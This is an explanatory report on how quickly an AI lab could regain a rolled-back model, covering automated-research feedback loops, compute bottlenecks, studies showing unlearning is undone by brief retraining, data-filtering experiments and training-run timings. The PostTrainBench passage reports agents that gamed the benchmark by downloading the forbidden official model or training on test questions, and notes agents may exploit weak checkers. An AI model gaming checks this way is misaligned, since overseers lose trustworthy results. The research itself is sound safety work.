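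The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how a lab reaches full automation. In the theoretical argument, the lab gradually shortens its training runs as its research speeds up, so a run that once took 100 days takes about 10 by the time software progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheets, the run still takes 100 days after research has sped up tenfold, as might happen if a lab automated its research suddenly. When Forethought shortened the initial run to 30 days, the spreadsheet results moved towards the theoretical ones.

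How quickly a lab recovers from a rollback depends more on the length of its current training runs than on the eventual speed of the research loop. A lab that had spent years shortening its runs could replace a lost model in a week or two, if the serial part of training allowed it. A lab with equally fast automated researchers would need far longer if it had jumped to automated research while its runs still took 100 days. Forethought adds that retraining could slow the loop much more if extra chips can't shorten the runs enough.

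Forethought's models leave out improvements that need no new pretraining run, such as post-training and more efficient ways to run the same model. A lab that has reverted only its latest RL is mostly regaining improvements of that kind, so the growth model without retraining describes its recovery better.

### Whether chips would limit the research

A lab keeps its chips after a rollback, but it must split them between automated researchers and their experiments. If experiments are the scarce resource, a lab with millions of automated researchers might make little more progress than one with thousands. The strength of this compute-bottleneck objection to the feedback loop depends on how easily a lab can replace experiments with thought, for example by designing them better or choosing them more carefully.

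Economists measure how well labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a lab with fixed compute hits a limit on research speed however much labour it adds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares each company's compute per employee with the price of an employee relative to the price of compute. If companies move strongly towards compute as it gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

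Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted research compute directly, σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. This gave a σ of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as the software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

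The data are too limited to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on one report for one company, that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. When they calculated the price of compute in another way, the favourable estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1.

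Supporters of the feedback loop reply that a limit may leave plenty of room for acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula, with σ at about 0.83, to calculate that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up a lab's research by a factor of at most about 30. That is well above any speedup a lab has measured so far. Small experiments offer another way around the compute limit. If a lab can predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but say that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

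A compute bottleneck would shorten the time needed to recover from a given rollback. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important in Forethought's formula. A lab with 1,000 times the labour of an ordinary lab would then work about 10 times as fast. If a rollback left it with a tenth of that labour, it would still work about 6 times as fast, because its speed was limited mainly by compute for experiments, which it still has. The rediscovery formula then gives about 1.5 months to recover 12 lost months. If speed depended on labour alone, the lab would fall from 10 times ordinary speed to ordinary speed, and recovery would take about 3.1 months. However, the bottleneck would also have made it much harder for the lab to reach tenfold speed.

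Compute should also limit a lab less when it is regaining old methods than when it is finding new ones. In Whitfill and Wu's less favourable version, experiments need more compute over time because frontier models keep growing. A lab that has rolled back is trying to regain a model it has already built, so the size of the experiments it needs stays the same. If it has doubled its chips since building that model, it can run twice as many experiments of that size.

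*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an extreme case in which a new algorithm helps only if the lab has enough training compute to use it. Better algorithms would then stop raising capability once the lab stopped adding chips. This concern comes from a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many improvements help more in larger runs. But a lab that keeps its chips has already used the methods it is trying to recover at the scale where they work, so the limit would affect it only when it tried to surpass the model it had before reverting.

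The same chips could support a large workforce of older models. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier company could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if AI reached expert level and cost as much to run as current models. They divide the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number an AI system uses to do a day's research. A lab that went back to a weaker model could still run it at this scale, but many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one very good one.

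### The length of each round of improvement

The growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but labs improve their AI in rounds. Each new model helps find the methods for training the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it determines how explosive the process can be. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres apart. The volume rises in steps, about one every tenth of a second, because each increase has to travel back through the air before it can cause the next.

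In Chan and colleagues' model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 19 months. Ord shows that real rounds of improvement can produce such a result only if their lengths add up to a finite time while their gains add up without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n months, the total time grows without limit, so infinite growth in finite time is impossible, however large the improvement from each round. The same is true if rounds have a minimum length.

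Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each round of improvement. Some rounds are short, as when an AI rewrites the software tools it works with, but these tools are only a small part of an AI's research ability, so the gains probably run out quickly. Improving pretraining takes months per round. With such a minimum, growth would speed up while labs were shortening their rounds, settle at a fast but steady rate once they couldn't shorten them further, and then level off as AI approached whatever limits exist.

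These limits may be a long way off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before reaching them, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. A lab that had lost a year of progress would have a modest part of that range to recover.

Ord's argument implies a minimum recovery time for any rollback that requires new training. If the lab still has its methods, it needs only one training round, however many generations it undid, because it can use its latest recipe directly. If it has lost methods that only the intermediate models could find, it may need to rebuild those models in order. With a minimum of 30 days per round, rebuilding three generations would take at least 90 days. Extra chips could shorten each round only down to the minimum, and faster automated researchers would not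 help once training was the bottleneck. The rediscovery formula has no such minimum, so its 9-day estimate would be far too short for this lab.

Ord proves that explosive growth depends on the whole future course of the process, so measuring r above 1 for a while would not show which of these patterns a lab was following. He suggests that regulators consider requiring companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and RL. From these reports, outsiders could also estimate how long each company would need to replace a withdrawn model.

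### How much AI speeds up research now

Which illustration is closest to a real lab depends on the current research speed multiplier, and estimates of it vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues gather several. In early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Becker and colleagues found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 4 times in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has also said that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

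All of these figures probably exceed the true multiplier for research progress. People misjudge how much faster they work with AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input, so if an engineer writes code four times as fast but still waits two days for an experiment, the project speeds up by much less than that. A multiplier between 1.2 and 2 seems reasonable for a lab in 2026, which makes the first row of the rediscovery table the most relevant. In that row, a lab that lost a year's worth of methods and remembered nothing about them would need most of a year to find them again.

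Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This return corresponds to r, except that the inputs include chips as well as people, and it is lower than Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. With these values, progress would accelerate without more staff or chips only if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

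The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI raised productivity fourfold between the two, the gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it would need for an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude from this that AI has not yet reached the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

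The 9% figure also implies that a lab reverting from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7, which scores one point lower, would lose at most about 8% of its research productivity. A five-point rollback would reduce productivity by up to about 35%. These losses are much smaller than those in the fast illustrations, and the lab would spend most of its recovery time on training or on searching for methods at close to its old pace.

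Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also report signs of heavier use. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft, and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

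AI's help with research may also be uneven. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest. METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve training code that people had already optimised heavily, and their contributions were small. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a lab can check results easily, as when it makes an existing model faster to run, and less with the basic design of models. If so, a lab would quickly regain methods that an agent can find and check in an afternoon, but people would still do much of the work of finding a lost model design.

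Multipliers could be much higher within a few years. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If that happens, a lab that rolls back in 2029 could rediscover its lost methods in days and then spend weeks training the new model.

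## Experiments on how fast a model relearns a lost ability

The estimates so far rest on assumptions about how much training a lost ability needs. Researchers have measured this directly in small models, mostly while testing safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. They start with a model that lacks an ability, train it on relevant material, and record how much training it needs to match a similar model that had the ability all along. That amount depends heavily on whether researchers trained the model normally and then suppressed what it had learned, or kept the relevant data out of training from the start.

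### Abilities that researchers suppressed

Machine unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it removes the knowledge or only hides it. They used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and sets of 785 facts, such as the years of historical events. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. After applying an unlearning method to a whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157.

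With each of three unlearning methods, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. The retraining material did not contain the answers to the test, so most of them must still have been in the weights. In a control experiment that supports this, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years that no model could have seen, and gave an untouched model the same kind of retraining on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, in a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%.

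Knowledge that a model acquires late in training may be easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. A lab that keeps its newest model and tries to train out a recently added skill might therefore succeed more often than the 88% figure implies. But the evidence comes from one dataset of invented facts, and the third method still failed.

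### Abilities that models never learned

Data filtering means removing material on a topic before pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with unlearning under the same conditions. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. One was trained on all the articles and then went through unlearning to suppress its knowledge of biology. Another was trained without the biology articles, and a third without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then trained each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a normal model.

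The model with suppressed knowledge needed 50 training steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The models that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 and 350 steps, or 85 million and 92 million tokens, which is about seven times as much. A normal model reads about 137 million tokens of biology in pretraining, so the filtered models needed roughly two-thirds of that amount.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the gap between recovering suppressed knowledge and learning knowledge that was filtered out depends on how thorough the filter is. They filtered medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole documents about medicine, and a finer one removed individual medical words and phrases from all documents. At the largest size, the model trained with the document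 filter needed 1.5 times as many tokens to learn medicine as a model with suppressed knowledge needed to recover it. The model trained with the finer filter needed 13 times as many. The document filter had let some medicine through, so the model trained with it had already learned some.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained the largest language models in these experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on 550 billion tokens, leaving out documents on biology that someone could misuse. They then trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing subject, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in pretraining. Earlier work had needed at most several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant to this training throughout the 10,000 steps, but a later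 paper on protein models treats the same result as recovery by the end of the run.

That later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), covers the widest range of model sizes. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as chatbots learn to predict text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, without proteins from viruses. Training on the missing sequences then brought models of every size up to the level of an unfiltered model within 1.4 billion tokens. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip that companies use in large numbers to train AI.

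Maiwald and colleagues also checked whether the recovered model was as good a starting point for further training as one trained with the data from the start. After more fine-tuning on laboratory measurements, the two models' scores differed by no more than 0.005, where 1 is perfect agreement with the measurements. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery raised errors on other proteins, but by less than a tenth as much as it lowered errors on viral proteins.

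| Study | Model size (parameters) | Missing subject | Training on the subject | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens, plus as much other text | About 5% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Proteins from viruses | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Under 0.5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology open to misuse | 305 million tokens, recovery disputed | About 0.06% |

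For the 90-day pretraining run in the earlier worked example, the first two shares would be between about 10 hours and four and a half days of training on the same chips. This conversion is crude because the experiments used such small models, but it shows how little of the original work a lab has to repeat when an otherwise complete model is missing one subject and the data is available.

Studies differ on how the share of pretraining needed to recover a lost ability changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, and so a larger share of pretraining. The larger models learned faster from each step, but they had also fallen further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Rathi and Radford found that the share shrank as models grew. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens,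 while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so pretraining grew faster than the training needed to recover. AI companies also increase the amount of training with model size, so Rathi and Radford's design is closer to their practice.

### Why a rollback resembles filtering more than unlearning

An earlier checkpoint lacks what the model learned later, just as a model trained on filtered data lacks the subject that was filtered out. Unlearning suppresses knowledge in a trained model but leaves most of it in the weights, where a little training can expose it again. Filtered models are therefore the better guide to recovery after a rollback, and they relearn 1.5 to 13 times more slowly than models with suppressed knowledge.

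This gives a lab a reason to prefer a rollback over unlearning if it wants an ability to stay away. However, relearning the ability after a rollback still takes only a short training run, even though it is seven times as long.

A filtered model also has less to relearn than many rolled-back ones. It has finished the rest of its pretraining, so it knows chemistry, reads well and writes code, and lacks only one subject. A lab that goes back a whole model generation loses some of every ability. A few days of training on one subject can't restore that progress, because it was spread across all the data and came partly from a larger model.

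After a rollback that undoes only post-training, some abilities should return faster than the filtering results imply. Rathi and Radford argue that models gain capabilities almost indiscriminately during pretraining, and that post-training mainly draws them out in a usable form. If so, the pretrained base already holds much of the knowledge behind a withdrawn skill, and retraining resembles exposing suppressed knowledge. The argument is weaker for skills that a model acquired through months of practice on long tasks, such as finding its way around an unfamiliar computer network, because the base may hold the facts without the practised skill.

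A study of restricted access is closest to the case of a lab that reverts to a base model and then adds a subject back from saved data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general material. This material left out four specialist subjects, including cybersecurity and nuclear physics, each of which had about 40 million tokens of its own. In one arrangement, they pretrained a base without any of the four and fine-tuned copies of it on one subject each. In another, they included one subject from the start. They report that their own method, which stores each subject in a detachable part of the model, matched both arrangements, which implies that adding a subject after pretraining worked about as well as including it from the start. However, Shilov and colleagues cite other work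 suggesting that material added after pretraining may be less effective, so the question is still open.

Larger models lose more when a subject is filtered out of their training data, so they have more to regain. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the filtered subjects but stayed small on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same trend when they measured the gap in training compute. Their largest model with the finer filter knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

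### Post-training by AI agents

AI agents can now do some post-training without human help. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pretrained base model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. Each agent had to find or create training data, choose a method, write the code and hand in a trained model. The benchmark uses four small base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, which cover mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program). Each base model also has an official version post-trained by its developer, which shows what specialists achieved from the same starting point.

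The setup resembles a lab reverting to a pretrained base with none of its post-training data or code. The rules forbid agents to download the finished official version, which would be like restoring the withdrawn weights. Some agents did so anyway, and others trained on the test questions. A separate AI model checked for cheating, and the researchers gave runs that cheated the starting model's score.

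In the results from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Progress had been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%. But part of the gain over the untrained models didn't require training. Those models often fail because they don't answer in the expected format, and showing them a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%.

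*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for newer agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the four bases. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 79% of the improvement that Qwen's developers made to this base. The March averages cover all four bases, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show exactly how much the agents improved.

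| Test | Untrained base (%) | After GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training (%) | Official version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 0 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Coding | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics | – | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |

Agents do best when the skill is narrow and a program can check every answer exactly. Function calling is such a skill, and even the March agents beat some official models at it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version of the model scored 67%. Competition mathematics also has exact answers, but it takes long reasoning, and in ten hours on one chip the agent restored only about half of the official score. Creative writing has no exact check, and the agent remained far behind.

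Results also varied a lot when the same agent repeated a task. On function calling, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% across the four base models, with a standard deviation of about 41 points between its three runs. The agents chose their data and methods anew in each run, so some of that spread comes from different choices. A lab that repeats a recorded recipe would avoid most of those differences, but one that has to develop a new recipe should expect some failed attempts.

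### What saved data and training tasks are worth

None of these studies compared a team that had its old data with one that had lost it, so the evidence for the value of saved material is indirect. For factual knowledge, the data seems close to essential. In Deeb and Roger's control experiment, training the model on 628 birth years taught it almost nothing about the other 157. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well, and gained little from examples of other families.

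Related data can partly make up for missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, and this closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the normal model's original score. The same training also improved the normal model, though, and the filtered model never caught up. A lab that discards suspect data but keeps related data could expect a similar partial recovery.

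The measured relearning times don't include collecting the data. Maiwald and colleagues exclude finding and preparing suitable sequences, and note that this is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public. An AI company's most valuable data is more likely to be private, such as records of agents at work or problems that specialists wrote for it. If the company no longer had this data, it would have to collect or generate it again before the short training run could begin.

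Checking saved data can also take more computing than using it. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, to filter their whole training collection. The four fine-tuning runs on the missing subject together took about 17 hours on two newer chips, or about 9 chip-hours per run. A lab that distrusts its data might therefore spend roughly 300 times as many chip-hours searching it once as it would on one run to relearn a subject. The search would still delay the lab by only a few days if the lab knew what to look for.

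A lab that has kept its documents could restore part of a model's factual knowledge on the day of the rollback, before any training, by putting them in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the missing subject. Documents would help less with an ability such as debugging a large program, because they can't supply a practised skill in the same way.

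For skills, records of what worked may matter as much as the data. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 post-trained Gemma-3-4B to write code. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after five hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the training done. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7% on the coding test, and another attempt with 30,000 reached 37.3%. The failed attempt took about 60% of the total time of nine hours and 20 minutes. A lab with a log of the settings that worked would have skipped that attempt. This saving is close to the two-thirds that the earlier rediscovery example assumed for staff who remember their work, although it comes from one run.

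Newer agent systems apply the same principle. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several of them have raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving the agent a more organised way to work. One of them, DataMaster, keeps a shared pool of the data it has found and a record of what it learned from each attempt. Large labs have far better records, and an agent working from them should need fewer attempts.

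Saved training tasks are likely to be most useful when they come with automatic checkers, as the function-calling scores suggest, because the lab can put an agent to work on them immediately and measure progress without people reading the answers. However, the cheating on PostTrainBench suggests that an agent doing the retraining may exploit weak checkers instead of restoring the skill.

### Small models, narrow skills and research ability

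The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the K2 Team's largest model. Shilov and colleagues say that their models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities, so they measured how well the models predicted text on the subject. Two models with equal scores on that measure may not be equally good at using what they know. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so their comparisons between sizes are less certain.

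Research ability is harder to restore than any of the abilities in these studies because it combines many skills. An AI system that can run a research project has to choose a question, write and debug code, read results correctly and notice its own mistakes over many hours. No single dataset contains all of this. Researchers could not have made a model that lacks research ability by filtering its training data, since almost all of that data contributes to the ability.

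PostTrainBench is also easier than rebuilding a general model because agents train for one test at a time. The model that scored 89% on function calling did not also have to write well or answer medical questions. A lab rebuilding a general model needs all the skills in one set of weights, and training for one can weaken another, as happened on a small scale with the protein models. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training, which aims at many skills at once, takes thousands of chip-hours even for these small models, compared with ten for an agent. Ten chip-hours is therefore a fair measure of how quickly a lab could bring back one well-defined skill with an exact checker, but a poor measure of how quickly it could bring back a model it had been using as a researcher.

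## Training records and the time rival labs take to catch up

Two kinds of full-scale evidence reflect a large lab's situation more closely than experiments on small models do. Some developers publish how many days and chips each stage of training took, and several organisations measure how long other companies take to match the leaders.

### The length of frontier training runs

Epoch AI lists training times for notable AI models from 2010 to July 2025. The six listed models that used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations each took between 89 and 104 days to train.

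| Model | Published | Computation (10^25 operations) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 35 | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 and took five fewer days to train, because xAI had far more computing power. At the speed of Grok 3's run, GPT-4's computation would take between five and six days, ignoring the parts of training that can't run in parallel. The length of a rerun can therefore depend more on the chips a lab has when it starts than on how long the original run took.

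Training runs have become longer since 2020, when GPT-3 took 15 days. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 language models that were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. If that growth continued, a run that took 90 days in February 2025 would take about five months in October 2026. However, the six largest runs did not get longer between 2023 and 2025. It is reasonable to assume 90 days for a recent frontier model, or five months to be cautious.

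Training runs are unlikely to grow much beyond nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2. A lab planning a longer run would do better to start later and train faster with improved methods and chips. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. If a lab had to repeat an 8.6-month run with three times the effective compute, and only 10 days of the work had to be done serially, the rerun would take about three months.

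### Stage timings from open models

The most useful timings for shallower rollbacks come from developers who publish their models' weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how long RL took for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which has about 660 billion parameters. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL directly from the pretrained base, which took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The RL for the final R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips.

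R1's training started from a model that had already learned from example answers, which probably explains part of the 2.5-fold difference. But the two runs had different goals, so a lab that began its rerun from stored answers might save less than that difference implies.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller record. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. It took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the first reasoning version. Pretraining, mid-training and a stage on long documents took 47 of those days.

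These timings include crashes and restarts, which took more time than the hour or so per failure described earlier would suggest. At the training speed the team measured, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 32 days on 1,024 chips. The main pretraining stage took the equivalent of about 40 days on that many chips, or 25% longer. A lab that calculates its retraining time from peak speed should add a similar allowance.

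Post-training took another nine days. The team spent about two days on supervised fine-tuning, trying four learning rates (settings that control the size of each update) at the same time. Preference tuning needed about 18 hours of training but took several days because the cluster was unstable. RL took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. A lab that already knew the best learning rate would need only a quarter of the chips for fine-tuning but would finish no sooner, because the four trials ran in parallel.

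The team then continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 chips to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. This took nearly half as many days as all the pretraining but only about a ninth as many chip-days. RL can take a large share of development time without using much computation, especially when a developer gives it few chips.

The speed of RL also depends on the lab's software. The Olmo team made its RL training four times as fast through better engineering. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a technique that updates a model's weights while the model is still writing its attempts at tasks. For a model with more than 100 billion parameters, each RL step took about 1,500 seconds on 480 chips, or roughly 58 steps a day, and would have taken more than twice as long without the technique. A lab that kept its chips but discarded this kind of code could find that a one-week RL stage took two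 to four weeks.

Other RL runs have been much shorter. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports times for 32-billion-parameter models, each trained on 256 H100 chips. A run on reasoning problems took about 44 hours, and one on agentic coding, where the model uses tools to work on software, took about 16. The researchers ran each experiment six times with different settings. For a third kind of task, tool calling, the final run took 18 hours, but they first needed two rounds of RL and two of fine-tuning to produce a suitable starting model.

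| Model | Training stage | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter coding agent | RL | 256 | 16 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 512 | 3.3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 512 | 8.3 days |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | Additional RL | 224 | 21 days |
| Olmo 3 Think | All post-training | Up to 1,024 | 9 days |
| INTELLECT-3 | All post-training, including trials | 512 | 2 months |
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining, mid-training and long documents | 512 to 1,024 | 47 days |

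### What the published records leave out

Most of these times cover only the runs that succeeded. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists about 53,000 chip-hours by stage and states that the total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. RL used only 763 of those chip-hours, equivalent to about an hour and a half on 512 chips, which is a poor guide to how long the team needed to get it right.

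*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work can come before a smooth training run. The final training of the team's largest model, which has 400 billion parameters, had no loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error). But the first attempts were unstable, and the team had to develop a new way to spread work evenly across the parts of the model. It had also trained models of 6 and 26 billion parameters beforehand, partly to test the data, design and code.

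The Olmo team likewise developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the 56 days don't include that research. Only INTELLECT-3's figure, two months, includes the team's trials. Comparing it with the nine days for Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much time trials add, although the models differ in size and the teams had different numbers of chips.

These omissions matter much more to a lab that changes its recipe to remove a fault than to one that repeats a recorded run. Ettinger and colleagues explain that developers still understand post-training poorly, especially RL, so they have to run several experiments to find the right settings for each base model. A lab with new rewards or training data would probably have to do the same.

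The published models are also smaller than the leading closed ones, and their developers spent less on RL. Scores were still rising when the INTELLECT-3 run ended, so a developer with more money would probably have kept training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how long each training stage takes. Their RL may last for months, though they can spread it over many more chips.

### Time to repeat each depth of rollback

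Combining these records with the retraining formula gives rough estimates for a large lab that trusts its methods and data.

| Depth of rollback | Published times | Estimate for a large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Latest RL | 16 hours to 21 days | 1 to 4 weeks |
| All post-training | 9 days to 2 months | 2 to 8 weeks |
| A whole model generation | 47 to 104 days, mostly for pretraining alone | 7 weeks to 4 months |

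The lower estimate for the latest RL is close to the time R1-Zero took. The upper estimate allows for a longer run than any in the table, partly offset by more chips. The two-week estimate for all post-training is close to the K2 Team's 13 days, and the eight-week estimate allows for trials like those that led to INTELLECT-3.

The seven-week estimate for regaining a whole generation comes from the earlier worked example, in which a lab with three times its original effective compute repeats a 90-day run and then its RL. The four-month estimate assumes a 104-day run at the original speed, followed by two weeks of post-training. If frontier runs now take five months, that estimate would be closer to six months.

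None of these estimates includes the time to find the fault, choose a remedy or test the rebuilt model. The estimates are least certain for the shallowest rollback, because nobody outside the companies knows how long their latest RL took.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How long companies take to catch up with each other provides a separate check on these estimates. Researchers often compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest models have usually been closed, so the open-weight models' lag shows roughly how long other developers take to match a level the leader has already reached.

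| Source | Comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 |

The May figure is an average since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as slightly wider than in October. *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026) found a similar lag in June on another combined index. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

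The length of the lag depends on how researchers count it. *How far behind is open-source AI* starts with an open model and looks back to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. A lab considering a rollback needs to count forward, from a score it has already reached to when someone could reach it again.

Epoch AI's scores give different lags depending on the direction of measurement. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Looking back from Kimi K2.6 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5, gives a lag of five months. Looking forward from GPT-5, which had scored 150.0, to Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of just over eight months.

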